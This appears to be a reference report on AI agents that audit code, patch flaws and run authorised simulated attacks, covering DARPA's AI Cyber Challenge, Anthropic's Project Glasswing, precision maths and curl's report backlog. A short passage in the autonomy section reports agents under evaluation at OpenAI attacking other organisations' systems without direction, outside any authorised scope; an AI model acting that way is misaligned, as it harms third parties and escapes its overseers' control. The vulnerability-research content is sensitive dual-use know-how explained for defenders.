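# Autonomous security agents: continuous code auditing, automated patching and simulated attacks

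## Background: finding flaws, fixing them and testing defences

Autonomous security agents are AI systems that search software for security flaws, write fixes, and attack an organisation's computers, with its permission, to test its defences. People have long done all three with specialised tools. Since about 2024, systems built on large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) have taken over a growing share of this work, with less and less human help on each task.

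Researchers use the word "agent" loosely. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers, which use the term for both single models with a few tools and teams of models with separate planners and critics. In this report, an agent is a language model that plans and carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. It takes in the state of the work, chooses an action such as running a program or searching the code, and reads the output before choosing the next action. The code around the model, called its scaffold, provides tools, memory, instructions and checks, so test results reflect both the model and the scaffold.

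### One flaw, from discovery to deployment

Suppose a company publishes a program that opens photographs. Each photo file contains a caption, and a number near the start of the file gives the caption's length. The program reserves memory for 256 characters, reads the number, and copies that many characters into the reserved memory without checking that they fit.

An ordinary file causes no trouble, but one with a stated length of 5,000 makes the program write far past the end of the reserved memory, over whatever data lies next to it. Often the program crashes. At worst, whoever made the file can use the overwriting to take control of the program. That possibility makes the bug a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not permit.

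Someone first has to suspect the flaw. Without tools, this is the job of an analyst, a security worker who investigates findings and alerts, tests defences or reviews fixes. The analyst reads the code, notices that the length comes from the file, and looks for a check but finds none. Two kinds of tool help. Static analysis examines code for flaws without running it. It can list every place where the program copies data using a length that comes from outside, but the list will include many copies that a check elsewhere makes safe. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs to see which make it fail. It needs a fuzz target, a small program that passes the inputs to the code under test. If the fuzz target never reaches the caption code, the fuzzer can run for months without a crash.

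Next, the analyst builds a proof of vulnerability, an input or procedure that shows the suspected flaw is real. For the photo program, this is a file with a false length that makes the program fail every time. The analyst then reports the flaw to the maintainer, the person who is responsible for the software project and decides which changes enter it. By custom, the analyst keeps the details private for a fixed period so that a fix can exist before attackers read about the problem. This period is commonly 90 days, according to Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) in *SoK*. The maintainer has other reports waiting and must perform triage, which means deciding which reports are real, which are duplicates and which matter most.

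In this case, a short patch, a code change meant to remove the vulnerability, makes the program compare the caption's stated length with the reserved space and refuse the file if the caption will not fit. A hurried maintainer might instead block only files that resemble the one in the report. That closes one route to the flaw but leaves the cause in place, a mistake that CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, calls patching the exploit. The code that reads the photographer's name may contain the same careless copy, which a patch to the caption code would not fix. A patch that passes the automatic checks is called plausible, whether or not it is correct.

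Once satisfied, the maintainer releases a new version. It protects nobody until operators, the people who run the software, install it, a step called deployment. If the new version breaks something, for example by rejecting photographs with long but legitimate captions, the maintainer or the operator may withdraw it and return to the old version. This is called a rollback, and it brings back the old flaw.

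### What an agent adds to scanners and fuzzers

Scanners and fuzzers already run unattended, but people still do the work around them. CSET notes that configuring these tools, running them and interpreting their output all take considerable expertise. An agent can do much of this work. It can compile the photo program, write a fuzz target for the caption code, start the fuzzer, read the crash and adjust the next attempt. It can also work out what the code does, as an analyst would, and trace a suspected flaw from one file to another.

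Google Project Zero (2024), a team of security researchers at Google, published an early real case. Its agent, Big Sleep, was given a recent change to SQLite, a widely used database program, and told to look for related problems the change might not have fixed. The agent formed a rough idea of what could go wrong and wrote a test, which failed because it needed a component missing from that copy of SQLite. The agent searched the code for a substitute, tried again and crashed the program, though through a slightly different bug from the one it was looking for. It then explained the cause accurately enough that its summary was almost ready to send. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release.

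The researchers later tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, but had not found it after 150 CPU-hours. This comparison slightly favours the agent, because the general-purpose fuzzer they used handles database queries poorly. The team thought a fuzzer built for the particular target would probably be at least as effective as the agent. The existing fuzz targets had missed the flaw because one left out the affected component and another contained an older version of it. An agent that reads the code might notice such gaps.

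Starting from a known bug also suits language models, because they are good at recognising patterns across large amounts of code and, according to CSET, most newly found vulnerabilities are variants of familiar patterns. But theorems in computer science show that no algorithm, including a language model, can decide for every possible program whether it has a given non-trivial property, such as containing no path to an exploitable state. If an agent reports no flaws in the photo program, the program may still have some.

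### How auditing, patching and simulated attack feed one another

Continuous auditing means repeating the search for flaws whenever the code changes. Automated patching produces a fix for each confirmed flaw. Simulated attacks test the running system. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. A red-team simulation is an authorised imitation of an attacker's whole campaign, which also tests whether defenders notice. Both depend on a scope, which sets out the systems that the tester, human or AI, is authorised to touch and the actions it is authorised to take.

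The photo program shows why an organisation would want to connect all of these activities. The audit finds the flaw and produces the file that proves it. The patching step then uses that file as a test, because a fix has failed if the file still crashes the program. The patch also gives the auditor a lead, since carelessness in the caption code is a reason to check the code for the photographer's name. After deployment, the testers try the flaw against the company's photo upload service and discover that one forgotten server still runs the old version, which reading the source code could not have revealed. The finding goes to the operator because the maintainer's code is already correct. The auditors then use the testers' route through the rest of the network to decide which programs to examine next.

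Attack skill therefore helps defenders prove that a flaw is real and test a fix. CSET warns, however, that a failed attack on patched code is evidence that the patch works but not proof, since another attack might succeed.

A case from Poland covers finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes, with people still in most of the roles. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, researchers at CERT Polska, the Polish computer emergency team, used the company's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software of MikroTik routers. They directed the work, tested the findings on real systems and verified their impact. MikroTik wrote and released the fixes, and CERT Polska then confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had observed. This is OpenAI's own account, which credits the models with speeding up the analysis.

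### From tournament machines to restricted models

The idea of automating this work predates language models. In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge. For nearly twelve hours, seven automatic systems found and patched flaws and attacked one another. DARPA's *CGC* describes bug hunting by people at the time as "effectively artisanal". The systems worked on an isolated network with software that the organisers had written for the contest.

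In 2024, Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, which moved the work to software in everyday use. In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), systems using language models from 2024 and 2025 found 54 of 63 flaws planted in real open-source projects, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

In 2026 developers began to restrict access to their strongest models for security work. On 7 April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a general-purpose Anthropic model as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic gave it to a group of large technology companies and other launch partners, and to over 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*). It added about 150 more in June (Anthropic,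 *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In September Google introduced Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber for trusted defenders (The Hacker News, *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs*, 2026). On 5 November, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers may use OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at first, because of concern that it could strengthen attackers.

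### Measuring autonomy and correctness

Claims about such systems are hard to compare. One company announces that its model "found" a flaw that an engineer had already pointed it towards, another reports thousands of findings without saying how many were real. Lbath and colleagues, who work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Université Grenoble Alpes and the University of Maryland, propose two scales to sort this out in their preprint of November 2026. The first borrows its structure from the levels of driving automation and defines each level of autonomy by the work that remains with the human:

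- A0: the system contributes nothing to the task.
- A1: it advises a human, who performs every action.
- A2: it carries out the specific steps that a human lays down.
- A3: it plans and runs the whole task, but a human prepares each target or steps in when it gets stuck.
- A4: it completes the task on a given target without any human intervention.
- A5: it chooses its own targets, works across many of them over long periods and recovers from its own failures.

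The second scale measures correctness. At C0 most results are wrong, and the autonomy level then does not count. At C1 most are correct, though each is still worth checking. At C2 results are correct as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten where nobody has published an expert rate. At C3 they are correct as often as an expert's on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years.

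Correctness here means precision, the share of delivered results that prove correct. It leaves out recall, the share of all flaws that a system finds. Lbath and colleagues chose precision because anyone can check a delivered result, while the flaws a system misses in real software remain unknown. An agent could earn C2 by reporting ten flaws, nine of them real, in a program that contains a thousand.

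They apply the scales to four tasks: discovering a flaw, validating it (which includes the proof of vulnerability), patching it and validating the patch. The table shows the highest combination they found for each task on real software by 7 November 2026, broken down by who could use the system. Open-weight models are models anyone can download and run.

| Task | Developer's own staff | Selected partners | Anyone who signs up | Open-weight models |
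|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discover | A5·C1 | A4·C3 | A4·C2 | A4·C2 |
| Validate | A5·C1 | A4·C3 | A4·C2 | A4·C2 |
| Patch | A4·C2 | A4·C2 | A4·C1 | A2·C2 |
| Validate patch | A4·C2 | A4·C2 | A4·C1 | A3·C1 |

The table ranks autonomy ahead of correctness, so A5·C1 in the first column does not mean that developers' systems are less accurate than their partners'. Those two entries come from July 2026, when agents under evaluation at OpenAI attacked other organisations' systems without human direction. The highest level of autonomy on the map therefore comes from an incident outside any authorised scope. Deployment and simulated attack on whole networks do not appear because no comparable way to check the results was found.

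In this scheme, a human checking an agent's results afterwards does not lower its autonomy level, since that check is how anyone measures correctness. For example, the earliest A4 entry for discovery is an agent from XBOW, a security company whose staff reviewed the agent's reports before submission. The reports went to HackerOne, a platform where organisations receive reports of flaws in their systems. By June 2025 the recipients had judged 72% of 886 closed reports genuine. Without that entry, Lbath and colleagues would date A4 from August 2025.

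Their chronology runs from A2 in early 2024, when models mostly filled in steps of pipelines that people had designed, to A4 for all four tasks by October 2025. Agents were therefore completing every task unaided some months before the restricted models appeared. In August 2025, correctness had reached C2 for discovery and validation, and C1 for patching and patch validation. The restricted models raised correctness further. Mythos Preview accounts for the C3 entries, and independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed.

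The map calls for some caution because AI agents built it and the preprint has not been peer reviewed. The agents searched more than 50,000 sources, scored the evidence and debated disputed levels, and two of the authors then reviewed each step. When those two first scored the 16 most recent entries themselves, they agreed with the agents' autonomy level on only 10. They then spelled out their rules, the agents rescored everything, and agreement on the highest levels rose to 15 of 16. Some of that improvement is to be expected, since the agents now had the reviewers' preferences.

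The evidence is also much weaker in the lower half of the table. Independent parties confirmed the top results for discovery and validation in the first three columns. The A4·C2 entries for patching and patch validation all trace back to one OpenAI report about its own patching pipeline, and most of the remaining evidence on patch validation also comes from developers describing their own systems.

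## Auditing code continuously: how an agent finds and proves a flaw

In a continuous audit, events in a software project trigger the search for flaws. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which held its final in August 2025, used three such events. The competing systems scanned the whole codebase when maintainers published a new release, examined merged changes and the code they affected, and judged whether alerts from a static analysis tool were right. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of the contest and draws on the systems' source code, the organisers' database and discussions with the teams. Some of these researchers belonged to the winning team and others to Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped organise the contest, so they knew it well but also had a stake in it.

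Scanning a change is a smaller job than scanning a whole project. The contest allowed six hours for it and twelve for a full scan. The changes that contained a planted flaw were 163 to 1,407 lines long, while the largest whole project had 4.9 million lines. But a change can make untouched code dangerous. If a developer raises the permitted caption length in one file of the photo program, the copying code in another file may still reserve only 256 characters. Theori, one of the finalists, ran two agents on each change so that the search would spread from the edited lines to the code that depends on them. One agent left out files that the compiler ignores, and the other read the complete change.

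### From threat model to proof

The agent first needs a threat model, an account of who might attack the program and which inputs they control. Anyone can send a photograph, so the photo program has to treat the contents of every photograph as hostile, but only the owner can edit its settings file. A crash caused by a malformed photograph is therefore a vulnerability, while the same crash caused by a malformed settings file is an ordinary bug. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) apply this rule in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, which compares 24 combinations of model and software on one production codebase. Anthropic now offers some customers a threat model builder, which maps a codebase, marks likely targets for attack and sets the order of the model's work.

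The agent then picks candidates, the places where a flaw seems likely. Reading everything takes a lot of computation, so most systems start with a simpler search. DeepSec, the open-source scaffold that Galea Curmi and Wilde used, searches the code for suspicious text patterns. On their codebase, this left about 150 files for the model to investigate. They call the codebase Conduit to keep its identity private while its flaws are undisclosed. The AIxCC teams also used static analysis and lists of functions that programmers often misuse.

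Instructions make a large difference at this stage, at least for weaker models. GLM-5.1, a mid-range open-weight model, found 30.5 confirmed flaws per run when told only to look for vulnerabilities. With detailed guidance on types of flaw and common false alarms, it found 71.5, but its share of false reports rose from 13% to 28%. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four models in this experiment, improved only from 80 to 86.5. Adding a map of which functions call which to the guidance helped only the smallest model find more flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran each combination twice, and the number of flaws found varied by as much as a third between runs, so these figures are rough.

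Next the agent filters its candidates, often by checking them again. In DeepSec the same model re-examines each finding in a fresh session and can reject it. Galea Curmi and Wilde reviewed 1,232 of these rejections and judged that 680 of the reports had been right. Some of these duplicated a finding that the model had kept, but the models discarded 455 real defects entirely, about one for every nine they kept (the count includes both ordinary bugs and vulnerabilities). Some AIxCC teams instead filtered candidates by adding up weighted scores from several models and tools.

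The agent has to run the code to prove that a surviving candidate is a real flaw. In AIxCC, a proof was an input that consistently made the program fail when a fuzz target passed it in. Several systems divided this work between one agent that tried to reach the suspect code and another that tried to make it fail. For the photo program, the first agent would produce a valid photograph with a caption, and the second would then falsify the caption's stated length.

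Crashes are convenient evidence of a flaw, but many flaws don't cause one. In Conduit, the largest group of confirmed flaws let someone bypass a policy the software should have enforced. To prove such a flaw, the auditor has to establish what the software should have refused, which a crash detector cannot do. Galea Curmi and Wilde therefore added a separate review of the source code, alongside trying to prove flaws by running the software.

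Finally, the agent removes duplicates. One flaw can produce many crashing inputs. The AIxCC system Lacrosse, for example, generated over 1,200 proofs of one flaw. Systems usually group crashes by the point of failure and the chain of function calls that led to it. If the grouping is too coarse, it hides real flaws. One contest project contained five separate overflows in a single long function, differing only in their line numbers, and some systems treated them as one.

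An alert from outside enters this sequence as a candidate. The AIxCC organisers sent out 13 alerts, 5 of them false. Some systems waited for a matching proof before judging an alert, so they could confirm true alerts but not dismiss false ones. The system from Trail of Bits, a security company, judged only one alert and got it right. Other systems had a model judge each alert on its merits. Two of these, from the teams 42-b3yond-6ug and Shellphish, got 10 and 9 of the 13 right.

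### How fuzzing and model reasoning help each other

A fuzzer can try a huge number of inputs quickly, but it mostly changes them at random. Suppose the photo program stored its captions in compressed form. Almost every random change would corrupt the compressed data, and the program would reject the file before reaching the caption code. A model can read the code that decompresses the caption and write a script that compresses a false one correctly. The fuzzer can then vary that file thousands of times a second, which would cost far too much to do with a model.

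Most AIxCC teams passed results both ways between their models and their fuzzers. The models wrote the fuzzer's starting inputs, and some teams asked them for new ones whenever the fuzzer got stuck at a particular point. Teams also gave the fuzzer failed attempts at a proof, since a near miss may need only a small change. In return, the models received the fuzzer's records of which code it had already reached. A few systems gave their models inputs that had reached suspect code without causing a failure.

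Five of the seven finalists searched for flaws both by fuzzing and by having models write proofs directly. The other two, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse, relied on fuzzing and used models for supporting tasks such as writing starting inputs.

### The AI Cyber Challenge final

Forty-two teams competed for a place in the final and seven reached it. Their systems then ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial language models. The organisers set 53 tasks but did not score five that lacked fuzz targets. The remaining 48 came from 24 open-source projects written in C and Java, with 16 full scans and 32 scans of changes. Eight of these contained no planted flaw.

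DARPA reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws planted in the scored tasks, or 86%. In the semifinal a year earlier they had found 37%. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that a language model could not reproduce an answer from its training data.

To see how hard the flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues later ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer on the same projects. They gave it 16 processor cores for each fuzz target, up to six hours and three attempts, and counted a flaw as reachable if any attempt found it. The last row of the table is calculated by subtraction.

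| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Parallel fuzzing could reach | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Only the AI systems found | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither found | 2 | 5 | 7 |

More than half of the flaws therefore needed no language model. The comparison favours the fuzzer, because the researchers ran it only on fuzz targets that they knew led to a flaw, whereas the competing systems had to divide their effort among dozens of targets. The organisers had also deliberately made many of the C flaws easy to find, to test patching and the removal of duplicates. The fuzzer did badly in Java partly because the programs required elaborately structured files, and partly because many of the flaws made a program hang or run out of memory.

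The 22 flaws that the fuzzer could not find are the contest's best evidence of what models add. Systems found fifteen of them by scanning code changes, which gave them a short stretch of code to read and good reason to suspect it. Others could be triggered only by a valid file in a complicated format, or by an input that would survive decoding or decompression. Zhang and colleagues credit the models with most of this advantage and cite FuzzingBrain, which combined models with only basic parallel fuzzing and still found several flaws the fuzzer had missed. They could not determine which technique found each flaw, however, because the teams' logs were incomplete.

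Two of the seven flaws that nobody found required encryption or similar calculations, which the models kept getting wrong. Several of the rest lay behind a single fuzz target in a library for reading PDF files. An easily triggered flaw there made the program hang repeatedly, which kept the search from reaching them.

### Why reliability decided the ranking

A proof earned a team up to 2 points, a patch up to 6 and a verdict on an alert up to 1. The points available for each fell over time, to half by the deadline. Teams could earn more by correctly linking a flaw's proof to its patch and any alert about it, but they lost points for a wrong link. The organisers then multiplied the score for each task by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate. A team that was right half the time lost only about 6%, and one right nine times in ten lost almost nothing.

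| Team | Final score | Main failures in the final |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | Unavailable on every Java task from one project |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | No recorded activity after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | 210.7 | No recorded activity after the fourth phase; lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | Lost 13.5 points for inaccuracy |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | A configuration problem |
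| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | A bug in its patch submission software |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | Crashed after exhausting its resources |

Team Atlanta led by the end of the second phase, but it built most of its margin after its nearest rivals had stopped working. Many of the flaws that plain fuzzing could reach were in tasks released from the third phase onwards, so any competent system that was still running could collect points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Theori would have come second without its penalty.

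Even systems that kept running missed flaws that an ordinary fuzzer could find, mostly for mundane reasons. The network analysis program Wireshark produced 47 fuzz targets of 455 megabytes each, which could fill a system's disks or exhaust its memory. One flaw appeared only on the second execution, so systems that tested each input once discarded valid proofs. Detecting another flaw required a different error detector from the usual one, and only Trail of Bits used it.

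The ranking is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about which approach to finding flaws works best. Shellphish coordinated 53 components and covered more techniques than anyone else, yet it missed flaws that basic methods could find. A company that audits its code continuously would face the same difficulty, because unfamiliar build procedures and full disks can stop an audit just as a weak model can.

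### Conflicting counts and the cost per task

DARPA first announced that 70 flaws had been planted, but the organisers later corrected this to 63. The number found stayed at 54, so a reported discovery rate of 77% uses the old total. DARPA's text also says the systems patched 43 flaws, or 68% of those "identified", but 43 is 68% of all 63 planted flaws and about 80% of the 54 found.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA published a count of 18 as the contest ended in August 2025, while reports were still going to maintainers. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, in ten projects, using the full competition database. Further sorting of the results probably explains the difference, and the later figure is the better one to use.

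DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task and compares it with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw. It does not define a task or list what the figure includes. The $152 cannot be total spending on computing and models divided evenly among the teams and tasks. Team Atlanta used 87% of its computing budget and 59% of its model credit, together about $103,000. Spread over seven teams and 53 tasks, that is roughly $279 per task for each team, even if the other teams spent nothing. Model charges alone could average $152, but DARPA does not confirm this. The comparison with rewards is also loose, because a company pays a reward for a confirmed flaw and a task could end without one.

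In October 2026, Galea Curmi and Wilde reported costs of $0.01 to $2.90 per confirmed vulnerability across their 24 combinations. These figures too cover running the models but not checking what they find. Flaws in harder targets cost more. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tested seven models on compiled code from the core of the Windows operating system, and the cheapest model cost $11 per distinct bug.

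### What reviewers confirmed in 2026

AIxCC tested models from 2024 and 2025 on flaws the organisers already knew about. In 2026 the most important evidence comes from unknown flaws in real software, where someone has to check each finding afterwards. The largest published check is from Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

By May 2026, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of these 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but rated only 1,094 (62.4%) high or critical. The model was therefore much better at recognising flaws than at judging their severity. Galea Curmi and Wilde noticed that other models also overstate severity, partly because they cannot see every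 protection around the code.

The 90.6% rate applies only to the 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical and that reviewers had reached by May. Anthropic's account does not show that these were selected at random, and the rate for the nearly 17,000 less serious findings could be quite different. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that Anthropic asks readers to trust its figures without releasing the details behind them. Anthropic says that details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. That is a fair reason to wait, but outsiders cannot check the rate in the meantime.

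Individual projects can also fare much worse than the 90% average. VulnCheck, a security company, describes a maintainer who received five findings from Mythos. Three were false, one was a bug with no security consequence and one was a vulnerability. Five reports are too few to contradict an average based on 1,752.

By 2 November, the programme had grown to 5,087 disclosed vulnerabilities in 680 projects, according to Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Lbath and colleagues report that an outside firm had reviewed 1,871 of these and that Anthropic sent the other 3,216 directly to maintainers. Anthropic said in May that it sends some findings without further assessment when maintainers ask for them. The published confirmation rate therefore does not apply to most of the reports sent.

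Publicly available models now reach similar rates under good conditions. In the comparison by Galea Curmi and Wilde, 94.5% of the security reports from DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, were true. This was the best of 24 results, all from one codebase and all measured after each model had filtered out findings it rated as doubtful. The worst combination reached 65.5%, and an earlier release of the same DeepSeek model reached 73.7%. Lbath and colleagues base their expert rating for open-weight discovery on the 94.5% figure, which is weak evidence for a claim about open-weight models in general.

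The Windows study points to a similar gap between strong and weak models. Its two leading models submitted 203 reports, and all but 11 were new bugs or valid duplicates. The other five models submitted 131, of which 47 failed validation. Across other systems and projects, Lbath and colleagues found that the share of reports that were confirmed ranged from about 5% at the curl project in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library. Anyone with a chatbot could send reports to curl, so the low figure reflects careless use as much as weak models.

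Companies can also buy this kind of auditing. In spring 2026, Anthropic released Claude Security to business customers as a public beta. It scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. In the first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. That shows demand, but Anthropic did not report how many findings customers examined and dismissed, so we can't judge the product's precision from this number.

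### What a clean scan leaves open

These confirmation rates measure only precision. Recall, the share of all flaws that an agent finds, can't be measured because nobody knows how many flaws real software contains. An agent can raise its precision by reporting only the flaws it is surest of, but this lowers its recall without anyone noticing.

Planting flaws partly solves the problem. The AIxCC organisers knew of 63 planted flaws, so they could calculate that the systems had found 86% of them. But the same projects contained at least 25 other flaws that the organisers had not counted, so the systems' recall for all the flaws in that code remains unknown.

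Pooling the findings of many auditors gives an upper limit on each one's recall, since the code may hold vulnerabilities that none of them found. In Conduit, 24 combinations of model and software, with two runs each, found 265 distinct vulnerabilities. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most precise model, found about 50 in a run, so its recall was at most 19%. The most productive model found 160 in two runs, or 60% of the total. One in seven of the vulnerabilities was found by only one model. The combined list is incomplete, because Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed a further 65 defects, not all of them security flaws, that none of the 48 runs had reported.

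Repeating an audit finds more flaws. A single run found between 68% and 91% of the flaws that the same model found in two runs, so a company that scans its code only once is likely to miss flaws that the same agent would report on a second try. Adding a different model also helps, because models tend to find different kinds of flaw, but neither step shows how many flaws remain.

Suppose an agent scans the photo program and reports nothing. It may never have opened the file with the caption code. It may have read that code and missed the flaw, or flagged the flaw and then rejected it on the second look. It may have built a correct proof and discarded it because of a fault in its test setup. The company receives the same empty report in every case, so it would learn more from a record of which code the agent read, which possible flaws it rejected and which tests failed to run.

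Even a record of what the agent read has limits, because an agent can read flawed code and miss the flaw. In the Windows study, each model inspected, on average, only 9% to 27% of the functions in a target. According to the logs, the models had inspected 40% to 71% of the flawed functions they never correctly reported, depending on the model. One open-weight model, GLM, inspected 113 of the 154 functions known to contain a flaw and identified 13.

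## Sorting and reporting findings

People have to triage the reports that an agent produces. A detector that does well in tests can still produce far more false reports than true ones, because flaws are rare.

### Why a good detector can bury its users

Suppose a detector examines a codebase unit by unit, where a unit might be a single function. Let *p* be the share of units that contain a flaw. The detection rate, *s*, is the share of flawed units that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of sound units that it flags by mistake. Then:

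precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

The numerator of the fraction is the share of all units that the detector flags correctly. The denominator is that share plus the share it flags by mistake.

If 20 of 10,000 units are flawed, a detector with a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 will flag 16 flawed units and about 100 of the 9,980 sound ones. Only 14% of its reports will be true. To reach 90% on its own, it could wrongly flag only about one sound unit in 5,600.

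A proof step, which tries to demonstrate each flaw before anyone reads the report, is usually an easier way to improve precision. If it keeps 90% of the true findings and 5% of the false ones, precision rises to 74%, while recall falls from 80% to 72% because the step discards one or two real flaws. The last two rows of the table repeat the calculation after the maintainers have fixed 16 of the 20 flaws.

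| Flaws in the code | Method | True reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Detector alone | 16.0 | 99.8 | 14% |
| 20 | With proof step | 14.4 | 5.0 | 74% |
| 4 | Detector alone | 3.2 | 100.0 | 3% |
| 4 | With proof step | 2.9 | 5.0 | 37% |

The same detector therefore has a much lower confirmation rate on cleaner code, where it raises as many false alarms but there are fewer flaws to find. The real drop would probably be steeper, because the last four flaws are the ones it missed the first time. This makes it hard to compare confirmation rates between a heavily audited project and a neglected one.

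The number of reports also matters. If 60 arrive each week and each takes 1.5 hours to review, the team needs 90 hours a week. With only 40 hours, it reviews about 27 reports and the backlog grows by about 33 each week. After ten weeks, more than 330 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait over twelve weeks before anyone opens it, which is nearly all of the 90 days that finders commonly allow for a fix.

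Better precision helps as long as most reports are false. In the example above, the proof step cuts the time spent reading reports from 174 hours to 29. But if all 60 weekly reports were true, the backlog would grow just as fast, and each report would also need a fix, whereas a false report needs no more work once it is rejected.

### curl: from false reports to too many good ones

The maintainers of curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, have had both problems, one after the other. curl has an estimated thirty billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about its security reports on his blog.

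From April 2019, curl paid rewards for vulnerability reports through HackerOne. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that they would end on 31 January 2026. The programme had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in payments. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports had described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed the large number of worthless AI-written reports, people misled by AI, and reporters who exaggerated their findings. One week in January 2026 began with seven reports in sixteen hours. Some described genuine bugs, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 16 January, but none was a vulnerability.

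Reports to curl fell sharply after it ended its rewards. The loss of the rewards may not have been the cause, because curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and Stenberg suspected that some reporters had not yet found the new address. Other open-source projects that paid rewards, including Ruby and Rails, had seen no comparable surge. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne without the rewards, partly because it could not publish rejected reports on GitHub.

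Then good reports began to arrive, and by late May curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg spent almost all his working time on them. For each one, he had to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, find out when the bug had entered the code and prepare a public advisory. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest and catch up on other work.

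In an October post titled "ignore the slop", Stenberg described the challenge as "high volume, high quality". He wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, but that hundreds of reports had arrived in the previous few months, all produced with some help from AI. From 26 October, curl asked reporters to file low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more people could help assess and fix them. Attackers can read those reports too, and Stenberg accepts that risk only for less serious flaws.

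"High quality" needs some explanation, though. In early November curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up for it. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
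| Completely wrong | 1 |

In the last case, following the advice would have created the very vulnerability that the report warned about.

Of the findings in the batch, 91% were bugs and 11% were vulnerabilities, so a precision rate means little until we know what the reviewers counted as a success. Stenberg concluded that the reports were good but labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. curl also now treats some unlikely problems as ordinary bugs, though it would once have called them low-severity vulnerabilities. The case VulnCheck described, in which five Mythos findings were reduced to one vulnerability, also involved curl.

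Maintainers cannot ignore the incoming reports. In September an Anthropic researcher used OSS Scanner to find a flaw in curl that could, in rare conditions, let a hostile server run its own code on the user's machine. It was the first flaw curl had rated high severity since October 2023, and the project brought its next release forward two weeks to fix it.

### What makes a report usable

In the backlog example, the team could keep up if the average time to check a report fell from 90 minutes to 40. AI already helps with the hardest part, because many reports now include a working demonstration of the flaw. But the reports also run to hundreds of lines and are repetitive. Stenberg would like the person submitting a report to write a short opening paragraph that explains the problem. Many of the OSS Scanner findings came with proposed patches. A few were almost exactly right, but the maintainers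 usually had to work out the fix themselves.

After their contest, the AIxCC teams also had to adapt their systems, which had produced data for a scoring program, to write reports that people could easily read, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA encouraged the change by offering the finalists up to $10,000 for each important project they helped secure, and it tracked how they dealt with the maintainers. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects.

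Companies that scan their own systems also have more findings than they can fix. In IT Brew's *Your AI cybersecurity scanner just found a billion vulnerabilities. Now what?*, Javed Hasan, chief executive of the security company Lineage, says he would first ask whether an attacker could use a flaw, and then how exposed the company is to it. A serious flaw on a machine that no outsider can reach may therefore be fixed after a lesser one on a public website. Hasan also thinks companies cannot catch up without automatic fixing, though as a vendor he has an interest in that view.

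### Which reports get fixed

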